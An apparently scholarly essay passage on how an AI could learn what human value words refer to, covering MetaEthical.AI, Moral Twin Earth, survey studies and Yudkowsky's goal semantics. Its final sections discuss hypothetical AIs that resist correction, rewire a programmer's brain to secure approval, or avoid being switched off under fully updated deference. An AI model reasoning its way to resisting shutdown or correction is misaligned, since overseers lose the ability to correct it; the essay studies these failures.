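
June Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, tried to write the whole procedure as computer code. The project, MetaEthical.AI, assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and complete, physically detailed causal models of the world and of every adult human brain. Ku compares it to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. The causal models follow those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which represent how variables depend on one another and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

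The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. Such an algorithm contains credences, which are degrees of belief, and preferences, including higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. A function *f* translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Roughly, it must satisfy this condition for every brain state *b* and every possible input:

*f*(the brain state that follows *b*) = the algorithm's state that follows *f*(*b*)

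The algorithm matches the brain's causal processes in the sense that we get the same result whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm.

A list of every brain state and its successor would pass this test without showing what the person believes or wants. The program therefore favours algorithms that describe the brain's behaviour much more briefly than such a list would. It also applies a principle of charity, favouring algorithms whose credences are coherent and whose choices serve their preferences at both levels. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's 2019 outline of the code, the algorithm should also explain as much of the brain as possible.

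This charity is weaker than the kind Williams and Lewis rely on. Someone who believed that strangers were suffering, and was glad of it, could still have coherent credences and choose consistently. To rule out that interpretation of an ordinary person, the program would have to rely on compression or on the brain's internal workings. Looking inside the brain may well help, because the same processes presumably produce beliefs about strangers and about friends, but Ku's criteria do not guarantee that it will.

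The program next works out what the algorithm's states are about. It starts with sense data, each of which refers to its own occurrence. All other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data. "Water" might mean roughly "the common cause of these sensations of wetness and those of transparency". Ku thinks a brain comes to refer to the outside world by reasoning about causes, so that thoughts about the causes of its sensations explain its behaviour better than thoughts about the sensations alone. Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist. It gives Oscar and his duplicate the same description, which picks out different liquids because their surroundings differ.

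To find what a person should value, the program simulates all the ways the person might continue to develop. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, better satisfy the person's higher-order standards, and avoid unrelated distortions such as bias or noise. It combines the resulting preferences, replaces the person's concepts with the things in the world they refer to, and then looks for a compromise among different people. Ku officially leaves open what people's higher-order standards are. Unofficially, Ku suspects that they support reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until the two are consistent, and does not expect every possible agent to share the same norms.

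Commenters asked Ku how to tell a distortion from a genuine value, since people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own higher-order standards do not govern. This gives the program a definite test, but someone whose standards came from a cruel upbringing would pass it.

Ku regards the test as an advantage over a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to simulate a whole person reflecting. A simulated person might stagnate or slowly go mad in such strange circumstances, and would bring along every bias that competition for status produced. Ku would rather extract the person's reasoning and leave the biases behind. But Ku had already found brains too messy to extract their standards directly, so the program also simulates whole continuations, and differs from Christiano's proposal mainly in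 how it weighs them.

MetaEthical.AI is written in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. In 2019, about 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. The code measures compression using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Ku knew of no other part that a computer couldn't calculate, and would substitute an approximation for it. Being written as code makes MetaEthical.AI much more definite than Yudkowsky's proposal, though precise code can still implement the wrong theory. Ku hopes eventually to add a way for the AI to check its theory against our concept of "ought" and correct it.

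### A thermostat and a demon

In the written discussion that followed a talk Ku gave on the project in 2021, Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, suggested treating a person's preferences as part of our model of that person, rather than as something inside the brain that an AI has to read. Ku replied that beliefs and desires are real, and that physical states count as beliefs or desires when they play the right role. Steiner asked what the right role was, since people's desires concern the outside world and not only the state of their own brains. A simple thermostat has a metal spring that opens and closes a switch. Until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, we can't say what temperature the thermostat is trying to bring about. Steiner thought that people's desires depend on their surroundings in a similar way. Suppose the first human a new superintelligence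 met was wireheaded, with a device directly stimulating the pleasure centres of their brain. The superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it met humans in their ancestral environment instead, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, though their brains would be much the same.

Ku took Steiner to be relying on a causal theory of reference, and replied that very simple systems refer only to their own sensory states. A thermostat does not represent heaters, while a human can think about whatever causes a sensation. This reply seems good for a wireheaded person who still remembers their friends and wants them to be well, because what they wish for does not change when the device is switched on. It is less convincing for someone who has spent their whole life attached to the device and may never have formed such a wish.

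Steiner answered that he was closer to descriptivism than Ku supposed. His concern was with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the exact state of every particle and could predict which button a person will press without mentioning beliefs or desires. Ku had said that attributing thoughts about the outside world gives a better explanation of a brain, and Steiner asked, "better explanation for whom?" The demon has no use for that explanation, so Steiner would want to tell it to interpret him by his own standards for having beliefs and desires.

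Ku's earlier remark about playing the right role answers the objection that beliefs and desires don't exist, but it leaves open who decides which role is right. Ku's program settles this by making the AI prefer compression and charity, even if the AI could predict everything from physics. The AI would interpret Steiner by his own standards only if Ku had chosen criteria that match them.

### Whether the AI has to copy human concepts

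All these proposals avoid writing a list of values into an AI, but each describes its target in human terms. Jackson's technique replaces only the moral words in folk morality with variables. Words such as "killing", "friendship" and "believe" remain, and an AI with a different ontology would have to know what these refer to before it could look for rightness. If we replaced every word, the theory would be reduced to the claim that some things stand in a certain pattern of relations. Putnam's argument implies that almost any sufficiently large world contains such a pattern, so at least some words must get their referents from something other than this pattern.

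Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar difficulty with "if people knew more". An AI might represent the effects of isolation with variables that no human has a word for. To work out what Fred would want if he knew about these effects, the AI would have to express them in terms he could understand. There might be several accurate ways to do so, and he might react differently to each.

Ku's program comes closest to avoiding the problem. The AI starts with a low-level causal model that need not mention friends or promises, and the chain of descriptions ends in sense data. A person's concept of a friend would become a long description of the causes of certain experiences, and the AI would search its model for whatever fits. The AI would not have to use the concept in its own thinking, just as a historian can explain what people meant by "witch" without believing in witches. But it would still have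 to reconstruct the concept in detail, along with every other concept that the person's values involve. Ku also writes the ideas of credence, preference and decision into the program.

Human categories matter again when the program looks for a compromise among different people, because, as a commenter pointed out, the result depends on which outcomes count as the same. Suppose we measure how far apart two people are by counting the pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite orders. Ann and Ben disagree only about whether friendship is better than comfort, and Cara and Dev disagree only about whether friendship is better than fame, so each couple is one pair apart. If the AI's ontology divides comfort into two kinds, and Ann and Ben disagree about how each kind compares with friendship, they are two pairs apart, while Cara and Dev are still one pair apart. A compromise based on these distances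 could change even though nobody's values had changed. Ku replied that the first version assumes an ontology, which might come from an oracle or from the AI's own model of the world.

No real AI has a complete model of anyone's brain. Ku expects a practical version to make its best guess from ordinary evidence about people, and says it would still need an accurate concept of what it was trying to approximate. Such an AI would have to learn what people mean by "friend" from what they say and do before it could use Ku's definition to work out what they mean by "good".

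## Do people who use a value word differently still refer to the same thing?

An AI that learns what people mean from what they say will find that they use value words differently. Suppose it serves many principals, some of whom say that a comfortable but solitary life is high in wellbeing, while others deny it. If they all use "wellbeing" to refer to the same thing, some of them are mistaken, and the AI can treat everything they say as evidence about that thing. If they refer to different things, what one principal says about wellbeing may not help the AI work out what another asked for. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question through Moral Twin Earth, which Horgan and Timmons devised in the early 1990s as an objection to Boyd.

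### The Moral Twin Earth argument

Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They reason with these words about people's wellbeing, usually do what they call right, and feel guilty after doing what they call wrong. But their judgements follow a different pattern. Imagine that everyone on Earth is a consequentialist, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce. Everyone on Moral Twin Earth is a deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and who asks whether everyone could will the principle behind an act. The argument then runs as follows:

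1. On Earth, the property of producing the most happiness regulates the use of "right".
2. On Moral Twin Earth, the property of following principles that everyone could will regulates the use of "right", although the word has the same practical role there.
3. If the causal regulation view is true, "right" therefore refers to a different property on each planet.
4. In that case, an Earthling who calls an act right and a Twin Earthling who says that it is not right do not disagree, because they are talking about different things.
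5. But they do disagree.
6. So the causal regulation view is false.

The fifth step rests on an intuition about what would happen if the two met. Suppose they discuss killing one innocent person to save many. The Earthling says that this is right, and the Twin Earthling says that it is not. Intuitively, they would go on arguing even if someone told them that different properties regulate their words. A chemist from Earth and one from Putnam's Twin Earth would stop arguing about water once they knew about the two liquids. One could say "water is H2O" and the other "water is not H2O", and both would see that they did not disagree.

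Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, accept that some apparent disagreements are not real. If Jones says that the national president is a crook and Smith says that the president is not, both may be right if they live in different countries. They call a theory chauvinistic when it treats a real disagreement as merely apparent because it ties a word's meaning too closely to how one group happens to use it. They treat common sense about such cases as evidence that is often strong but that other evidence could outweigh.

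Horgan and Timmons also think the problem arises between people on Earth. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether governments may spend money on welfare. Nozick objected even to public schools, and Putnam thought that Nozick gave far too much weight to property rights. Both had thought hard and knew the relevant facts, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated the two men's moral words, the causal regulation view would imply that they were talking about different things. An AI with both men as principals could not then have treated "fair" as referring to a single property.

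### What the four views predict

On the causal regulation view, the two planets refer to different properties, unless some third property regulates the word on both.

If one very natural property roughly fits how both planets use the word, reference magnetism can give it the same referent on both, as in the invented scores for "wrong". But if the consequentialist and deontological properties are about equally natural, the word may refer to a different property on each planet. Jesse Hambly raises another worry in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*. Suppose people apply a word to exactly the things they believe to be *F*, and listeners always infer from it that something is *F*. If the word nevertheless refers to a more natural property *G*, it doesn't refer to the property people use it to communicate. An AI that pursued *G* would ignore what its principal was trying to communicate.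 The worry is less serious for moral words than for most, because people use them too inconsistently for any one *F* to match.

If practical role fixes reference, "right" refers to the same property on both planets, because it has the same role on both in the thought experiment. Hambly notes that philosophers often take the argument to support this view. But the view implies that the two communities refer to the same property however much their judgements differ, which is why Schroeter and Schroeter doubted it in the case of Doug and his pizza.

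According to idealised descriptivism, whether two communities refer to the same thing depends on where reflection would lead them. In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons imagine that ideal reflection would lead all humans to a consequentialist theory and all Martians to a deontological one. If each word refers to whatever fits its users' mature theory, humans and Martians refer to different properties. A moral functionalist could try to avoid this by using only platitudes that both communities accept. Horgan and Timmons reply that the uncontroversial platitudes do not single out a definite property.

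So only the practical role view guarantees that the two communities refer to the same thing, though each of the other three views allows it. Horgan and Timmons, as expressivists, think that the communities can disagree even if they don't refer to the same thing.

### Doubts about the case itself

Some critics reply that Horgan and Timmons have not told us enough about Moral Twin Earth to know what its people are talking about. Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that the disagreement disappears once we fill in the details. Depending on what explains the differences between the planets, either the Twin Earthlings really agree with us or they are not making moral judgements at all. They could plausibly agree with us if, for example, they live in conditions where strict rules produce the most happiness. Neither reading seems to apply to Putnam and Nozick.

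The comparison with "water" is also less close than it looks. People on Putnam's Twin Earth have never come across H2O, but people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth constantly come across both moral properties, because most kind or honest acts have both. Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson pointed out in 1999 that if Twin Earth had both H2O and XYZ, and H2O did there what it does here, no one would say that the Twin Earth word "water" referred only to XYZ.

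Pekka Väyrynen builds on this point in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Boyd's condition requires that what people say with a word tend to become true of its referent. If both communities keep reasoning about what is good, without bias or bad luck, their views will either converge or not.

If the two communities converge, the best explanation is that one property regulated the word on both planets all along. Boyd's theory then implies that they share a referent, as intuition suggests. If they never converge, at most one community is getting closer to the truth about goodness. The other might not be because "good" has a different role there, because its people began with too many false beliefs, or because they reason less reliably. Väyrynen argues that whichever explanation is right, we no longer have a clear intuition that the two communities refer to the same thing. The second community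 might even be reasoning well about some other property, which he calls "quoodness".

In an intermediate case, both communities might become more accurate about acts that have both properties but still disagree about the rest. Väyrynen replies that they would still differ about those shared cases. Both might praise a gift to a hospital but disagree about whether it would still have been good if it had made fewer people happy. He adds that, under a later suggestion by Boyd, if the two communities came to pursue incompatible forms of human flourishing, "good" might refer partly to each.

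This reply works best for disagreements that further reasoning would resolve. But Putnam and Nozick still seem to disagree even if we suppose that they would never have converged. Väyrynen also assumes that there is a truth about goodness, which one community approaches and the other misses. A realist is entitled to assume this, but Horgan and Timmons can still ask why our word should refer to goodness and the other planet's to quoodness, when the people there could tell the same story with the names reversed.

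Janice Dowell (2016) doubts that the intuition is good evidence. Putnam asked a question in English about what counts as water, which competent English speakers are well placed to answer. Horgan and Timmons instead ask whether speakers of an imaginary foreign language mean what we mean. Dowell holds that to be competent with the word "right", people only need to be able to use it to coordinate, communicate and gather information, and that they don't need to know which similarities between two languages would make a foreign word mean the same.

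Mark van Roojen replied that translators make such judgements all the time, and that these may be good evidence even if they draw on more than competence with one's own language. Hambly expects Dowell to answer that translation is a job for field linguists, not philosophers, and suggests asking field linguists. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015), Horgan and Timmons defended the intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain them away. They argued that, on the best explanation of why we have these intuitions, we can trust them.

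### Disagreement without a shared referent

Other critics accept the intuition that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling really disagree, but not the inference that they must therefore mean the same thing by "good". R. M. Hare had used an imagined argument between a missionary and a cannibal to defend this kind of inference. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) object to it in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. If they are right, the fourth step of the Moral Twin Earth argument fails, because the Earthling and the Twin Earthling could disagree even if they referred to different properties.

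Finlay (2017) divides most replies of this kind into two groups. In the first, the speakers express conflicting attitudes towards an act. David Merli and David Copp, for instance, suggest that the two communities disagree about what to do, all things considered, though not about what is morally right. In the second, the speakers disagree about how to use words, as Plunkett and Sundell propose. Two members of a sports council may know everything about chess and still argue about whether it is a sport, because funding depends on the answer. Similarly, people on the two planets might be arguing about which property should be called "right", a word that influences how people behave.

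Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, argue that the speakers' ordinary beliefs conflict too. They defend a view like Jackson and Pettit's, and assume for the sake of argument that it implies the two communities' moral words refer to different things. Sonya, from Earth, says "giving to charity is obligatory", and Kano, from the other planet, says "giving to charity is not obligatory". Each sentence is true in its speaker's language. But Sonya's background beliefs about obligation lead her to conclude that there are weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, while Kano's similar beliefs lead him to conclude that there are not. These conclusions contain no moral words from either planet, and they cannot both be true.

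Elliott and Isserow contrast this with a merely verbal dispute. Kano seems to say that it is fine to torture puppies for fun, and Sonya is horrified until she learns that on his planet "torture" means "play with". They then have nothing left to disagree about. In the charity case, explaining what the words mean would not resolve the disagreement, because Kano would still see no strong reason to give.

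This seems right, but only if Sonya and Kano mean the same thing by "reason". Hambly points out that one can construct the thought experiment for "ought" and "reason" just as easily as for "right". If different properties regulate "reason" on the two planets, Sonya's and Kano's conclusions about reasons may both be true as well. Elliott and Isserow could appeal instead to other beliefs on which the two differ, such as beliefs about how a virtuous person will behave. But they eventually need either a word that refers to the same thing on both planets or a conflict between attitudes rather than beliefs.

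The replies in this group may save the causal regulation view and idealised descriptivism from refutation, but they do not give the two communities a common referent. If these replies are right, an AI with many principals could not treat a sincere argument between two people about wellbeing as evidence that they had asked it for the same thing, even if neither was confused about the other's language.

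### Cases with only one person

Neil Sinhababu and Jesse Hambly have tried to make the objection without mentioning disagreement. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* describes an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse explains that the astronaut comes from one of two nearly identical planets. On one, the total amount of happiness regulates moral words, while on the other, treating people as ends in themselves does. She tries to find out which planet it was by asking whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The astronaut says this would clearly be wrong. Investigators then find that the ship came from the first planet, so the crash must have damaged the part of the astronaut's brain that makes moral judgements.

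Sinhababu thinks that learning where the ship came from does not settle whether the astronaut should conclude that pushing the man is right. It would settle similar questions about other words. If the astronaut had said that water was H2O, and then learned that XYZ regulated the use of "water" at home and that brain damage had scrambled the memory, it would be sensible to accept that water is XYZ. Likewise, an astronaut who misremembered a friend called Ben as short would accept the correction after learning which person the name was connected to.

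The astronaut case avoids several replies to Horgan and Timmons. It involves no disagreement, so it does not matter whether people can disagree without sharing a referent. The astronaut answers a moral question in their own language, as Putnam's readers answer a question about water, so Dowell's objection about imaginary foreign languages does not apply. Sinhababu adds that the case is a problem for a theory Dowell takes from Millikan, on which a word refers to whatever it matches when it serves the function that explains the word's survival.

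A defender of causal regulation could say that the astronaut is slow to see what follows, as people were once slow to accept that whales are not fish. They would then have to explain why the astronaut corrects beliefs about water and Ben immediately. A convinced utilitarian may also readily agree that pushing the man is right. For such readers, Sinhababu suggests a planet where "right" is regulated so that it applies to killing strangers.

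Sinhababu's second case is set in a society like ours, where people hope that prejudice is disappearing. Politicians who are proud of their racism and sexism win power and try to change popular morality. Suppose they succeed, and over the whole of history racial, class and gender hierarchies turn out to regulate "right" more strongly than anything else. The causal regulation view would then imply that racism is right. Boyd's answer about the divine right of kings was that royal interests influenced what people said without making it true. That answer is less helpful here, because what people say about right and wrong does come to fit the hierarchies. Boyd would have to argue that only bias could produce such a result, and for that he would again need a theory of what goodness is.

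Hambly's version concerns reasoning. He adapts it from Paul Boghossian's story about Peter, whom someone secretly moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth. After some time there, Peter looks at a lake, remembers a lake on Earth, and concludes that both contain water. According to externalists about "water", he now has two concepts where he thinks he has one, and his argument is no better than the inference that a river bank and a savings bank are both banks of the same kind. Hambly imagines that Simon makes the same journey to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". Simon then reasons:

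1. James did what he ought to do. (James lives on the new planet.)
2. John did what he ought to do. (Simon is remembering something that happened on Earth.)
3. So James and John have each done what they ought to do at least once.

If causes fix what "ought" refers to, Simon uses the word to refer to different things in the two premises. Hambly finds it very plausible that Simon refers to the same thing in both. It is less clear whether Peter keeps referring to the same thing by "water", because what "water" refers to does seem to depend on what is in the lakes.

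Simon, unlike Peter, would notice that his new neighbours use the word differently, so one might expect him to conclude that it means something else there. Hambly replies that people on Earth rarely draw this conclusion when they meet someone with different moral views, and that Simon might gradually adopt the local standards, as migrants sometimes do. Reference magnetism provides a better objection. If one very natural property fits the use of "ought" on both planets, the word's referent never changed and Simon's reasoning is sound. Hambly answers that no existing account of naturalness is both plausible for value words and useful to a causal theorist. Simon's case therefore counts against causal regulation alone, but it counts against a version supplemented by magnetism only if those doubts about naturalness are justified.

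### Experiments on moral disagreement

The arguments so far depend on what philosophers find intuitive. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked members of the public about similar cases. In one, a man named Dylan buys a new knife and tests it by stabbing a passer-by. An American student, the same in every version, says this was wrong, another person says it was permissible, and participants judge whether at least one of the two must be mistaken. Participants tended to say yes if the second speaker was also American, but not if the second speaker was an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology. When the second speaker belonged to a traditional warrior culture in the Amazon, their answers were near the middle of the scale.

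Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, used this design to test whether disagreement implies conflicting claims. In their first experiment, some of the 248 participants, recruited online, judged whether one speaker could appropriately reject the other's claim by saying "No", which philosophers often use as a test of disagreement. The rest judged whether at least one speaker must be incorrect. In the second experiment, 521 participants judged directly whether the two speakers disagree. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

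| Who says the stabbing was not wrong | First experiment: appropriate to say "No" | First experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree | Second experiment: one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same culture | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Someone from an Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The gap between the two questions was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrial in the first experiment, but in all three cases in the second. A third experiment, with 299 participants, compared the extraterrestrial's moral claim with an extraterrestrial's claim that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. For the moral claim, the averages were 5.1 for saying "No" and 3.7 for one speaker being incorrect. For the Napoleon claim, they were 5.6 and 5.2, which did not differ significantly.

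Khoo and Knobe conclude that people recognise moral disagreements in which neither side has to be saying anything false. They suggest that people disagree when they make incompatible proposals about what to accept in a conversation, much as two friends disagree if one says "let's get a coffee" and the other says "no, let's get a beer". If this is correct, Horgan and Timmons are right that we would disagree with distant communities, but they can't infer from this that our moral words mean the same as theirs.

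The figures do not quite establish that much. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so no individual said both that the speakers disagreed and that neither had to be wrong. An average of 4.2 is also close to the middle of the scale, which may mean that participants were unsure or divided. Participants also did not learn whether the extraterrestrial's word guided action as ours does, or what regulated its use, so the experiments tested a looser case than Moral Twin Earth.

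What people mean by "wrong" is also hard to separate from what they believe about morality. Most participants in Pölzler and Wright's survey (*Anti-Realist Pluralism*, 2019) denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Someone with that opinion might say that neither speaker has to be incorrect, whatever "wrong" means. Khoo and Knobe themselves describe two people in different places who make opposite claims about the speed of light "here". Whether we think one of them must be mistaken depends on what we believe about physics as well as on what "here" means.

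### Experiments on natural-kind words

The contrast between "right" and "water" assumes that people would refuse to call XYZ "water". In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) tested this with stories about water, gold and tigers. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a substance or animal that looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different underlying nature. They could answer that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly a member at all.

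For water, 54% said the liquid was water in one sense but not in another, 25% said it was not water, and 21% said it was. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold, at 68%, and for tigers, at 42%. Another group read about things that also looked different from the familiar kind, and between 69% and 81% said these were not members of the kind. In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two senses separately on a seven-point scale. When appearances matched, they leaned towards accepting both, with average ratings of 4.7 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.4 for "there's a sense in which it is not truly".

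Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä reached a related conclusion from three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019). Both appearance and underlying nature affected whether people applied a word to a new sample, and their judgements came in degrees, depending on how similar the sample was to familiar ones.

A later study, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), gave 600 participants the same type of story, with three different sets of questions. The results did not support the idea of two senses, but fitted the view that underlying nature alone determines membership. The earlier study's wording may explain part of the difference, since people easily agree that there is "a sense in which" almost anything is true. In Tobia and colleagues' first experiment, between 15% and 25% of participants chose the answer with two senses even when the sample neither looked like the familiar kind nor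 shared its underlying nature. Far more chose it when the appearances matched, so appearance probably does have some influence.

Expertise may matter too. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* compared chemists with laypeople and found partial support among the chemists for the view that H2O is the essence of water. Laypeople also know the formula, but it probably matters less to them. If ordinary speakers defer to chemists, as Putnam thought, a survey of ordinary speakers could miss part of what fixes the referent.

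### What judgements about cases can show

An externalist has a principled reason not to treat any of these surveys as decisive, because if people can be wrong about what water is, they can also be wrong about what "water" refers to. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, stresses that survey answers are only people's first reactions to a story. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested the standard method for studying names, which uses stories like Kripke's about Gödel, and concluded that the answers had never tracked what researchers wanted to measure. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends studying how people use words instead of asking for their intuitions about reference, and finds that no single theory fits every word for a kind.

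Surveys can still count against particular arguments. The Moral Twin Earth argument would lose its support if few people shared the intuition that we disagree with Twin Earthlings, and it needs another premise if many people recognise disagreements in which nobody is mistaken. But no survey of this kind identifies the property that "wrong" refers to, or shows that there is one.

How people respond to new information is better evidence, as it was for Archimedes and his gold. One could give some people the astronaut's story and others the same story about water, and count how many change their answers. An AI could similarly observe how principals who use "wellbeing" differently respond to the same facts about, say, lonely people in comfortable homes. If both sides begin to count friendship as part of wellbeing, that supports a shared referent on both the causal regulation view and idealised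 descriptivism. If each side becomes surer of its original opinion, then on those two views they were probably talking about different things. On the practical role view, they may still have been talking about the same thing, with one side mistaken about it.

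## Can an AI follow human labels back to the thing intended?

Everything an AI learns about "wellbeing" comes from people, through what they say, which examples they choose and which answers they approve. If the word has a referent, it is one cause of this behaviour, along with people's moods, mistakes and habits. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that an AI treat its goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing. He called this external reference semantics.

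### A goal as a hypothesis

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat even its most basic goals as guesses, the way people usually treat their plans. Someone walking to a shop for milk turns back on hearing that the shop is shut, because the walk was only a guess about how to get milk. An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist changes to them. If it has three goals and lets its programmers delete one, its future self will pursue only the other two, which is a loss by its present goals.

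He used "Friendliness" for whatever benefits people and does not harm them, and distinguished three ways in which an AI might think of it as a goal:

1. I am trying to achieve whatever my stored concept of Friendliness contains.
2. I am trying to achieve this description: fulfil people's requests, respect their wishes, and so on.
3. I am trying to achieve the thing that this description approximates.

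An AI that aims at the contents of a stored concept can succeed by overwriting the concept with something easier to achieve. An AI that aims at the description has no reason to do that, because the new contents would not fit the description. For the same reason, it will resist programmers who try to correct it. An AI that aims at the thing described avoids both problems. It can treat a correction as information about the thing, and it gains nothing by editing its own concept, just as changing its concept of the sky from blue to green would not change the sky. The speakers in Putnam's story similarly talked about water before they knew what water was.

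Yudkowsky gives an example with numbers. An AI thinks that some action X is probably Friendly, and it has views about how often its programmers would comment and how often they would be right. Out of 100,000 ways the world might be, it expects the following:

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
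| X is unFriendly (10,000) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

Before anyone speaks, the probability that X is Friendly is 90%. If the AI hears "X is Friendly", only the 72,100 cases in the first column remain, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. If it hears the opposite, the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. Silence raises the probability that X is Friendly to 95.24%, because these programmers are quicker to object than to approve. An AI that reasons like this has a motive to ask questions and to avoid anything that would cut it off from the answers.

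The table assumes, however, that the programmers know what Friendliness is, and the AI takes this on their word. Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular and says it limits the AI's trust in them. If the AI reads about human psychology and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers overrate everything they say, no statement of theirs can make it more than 99.8% confident. A deliberate lie would do more damage, because it would cast doubt on all their statements at once. A principal who equates wellbeing with comfort is neither lying nor careless, but their statements about lonely people will all be wrong in the same direction. An AI that relied on the table would become almost certain that a comfortable recluse was doing well.

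Yudkowsky also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If an AI raises or lowers the weight of each goal whenever a programmer speaks, its real goal may be whatever makes the programmer speak. In one example, a programmer tells the AI that it has misunderstood him and should have had different goals. The AI concludes that its true goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain to maximize that satisfaction. External reference semantics requires a goal to refer to something, but does not specify what makes it refer to one thing rather than another.

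### Tracing the goal to its human causes

Later in the book, Yudkowsky tries to supply the connection with what he calls causal validity semantics. The AI regards its whole design, including how it reasons about goals, as the effect of a chain of causes that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes to their intentions. The AI should undo the effects of any extraneous cause that interferes with this chain. If it is typing "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r", it deletes the "q" and carries on. It should also correct bugs in its own code and any part of its design that fails to do what the programmers had pictured.

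Yudkowsky adds the rule that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. If the AI begins to suspect that its programmers are fundamentally wrong about its purpose, they cannot reassure it, because it will also doubt whatever they say. But the AI got the idea of having a purpose from them. If human thinking about morality is worthless, the AI's reason for pursuing something else is worthless too.

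In *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (2002), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote a conversation between a programmer and an AI to show what such an AI should be able to understand. The programmer tells the AI that if its programmers are horrified by what it plans to do, they have probably made a mistake in building it. This is only a clue, since selfish programmers might be horrified to learn that they will not become kings of the world, though they would change their minds if they became more intelligent. Until the AI is much wiser than its programmers, it should defer to them, because deferring to mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error and overruling correct ones is not. The AI answers that in a real case the foundations of its reasoning might override this advice. Yudkowsky was still tentatively ready to call the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI could recognise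 any flaw he could imagine as a flaw.

That seems too optimistic. Causal validity semantics resembles Kripke's chain of speakers, and it inherits the qua problem, because a programmer's compassion, vanity and upbringing all helped to produce the code. A typing error is clearly extraneous, since the programmer would disown it at once, but the programmer may be proud of a prejudice that shaped the same code. Yudkowsky's answer was to look past individuals to what nearly all humans share. If we add everyone's wishes together, selfish wishes mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while concern for others accumulates. But a bias that most people share, such as indifference to animals, would accumulate too. The test of what people would think if they were more intelligent goes further, and points towards the idealised description Yudkowsky later proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated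 Volition*. He also admitted that his rule about validity had no obvious stopping place, since nothing on the lifeless Earth was a valid cause, and so something without validity must at some point have produced something with it.

### Fully updated deference

An AI that is unsure what its goal refers to seems to have a good reason to let people switch it off. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a research programme on this idea. In their assistance games, an AI tries to maximise a person's utility function, a numerical measure of how much the person wants each outcome, but it has to infer that function from the person's behaviour. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the AI was about to do something they did not want.

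*Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital article, argues that such an AI would defer to us only while it still had something to learn from us. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI infers that blue paperclips are wrong, but if it guesses between the other two, it has only an even chance of being right. Being switched off looks better than guessing, provided that people left to themselves would achieve at least half of what the AI is after. But by its own standards, the AI would do better still to avoid being switched off, find out which of the two people want, and make that. If it can foresee reaching this point, it has a reason to resist from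 the beginning.

The Arbital article considers some repairs. Designers might make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about its true goal, but then it would have no reason to defer to humans. If they instead gave it doubts that no observation could settle, it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

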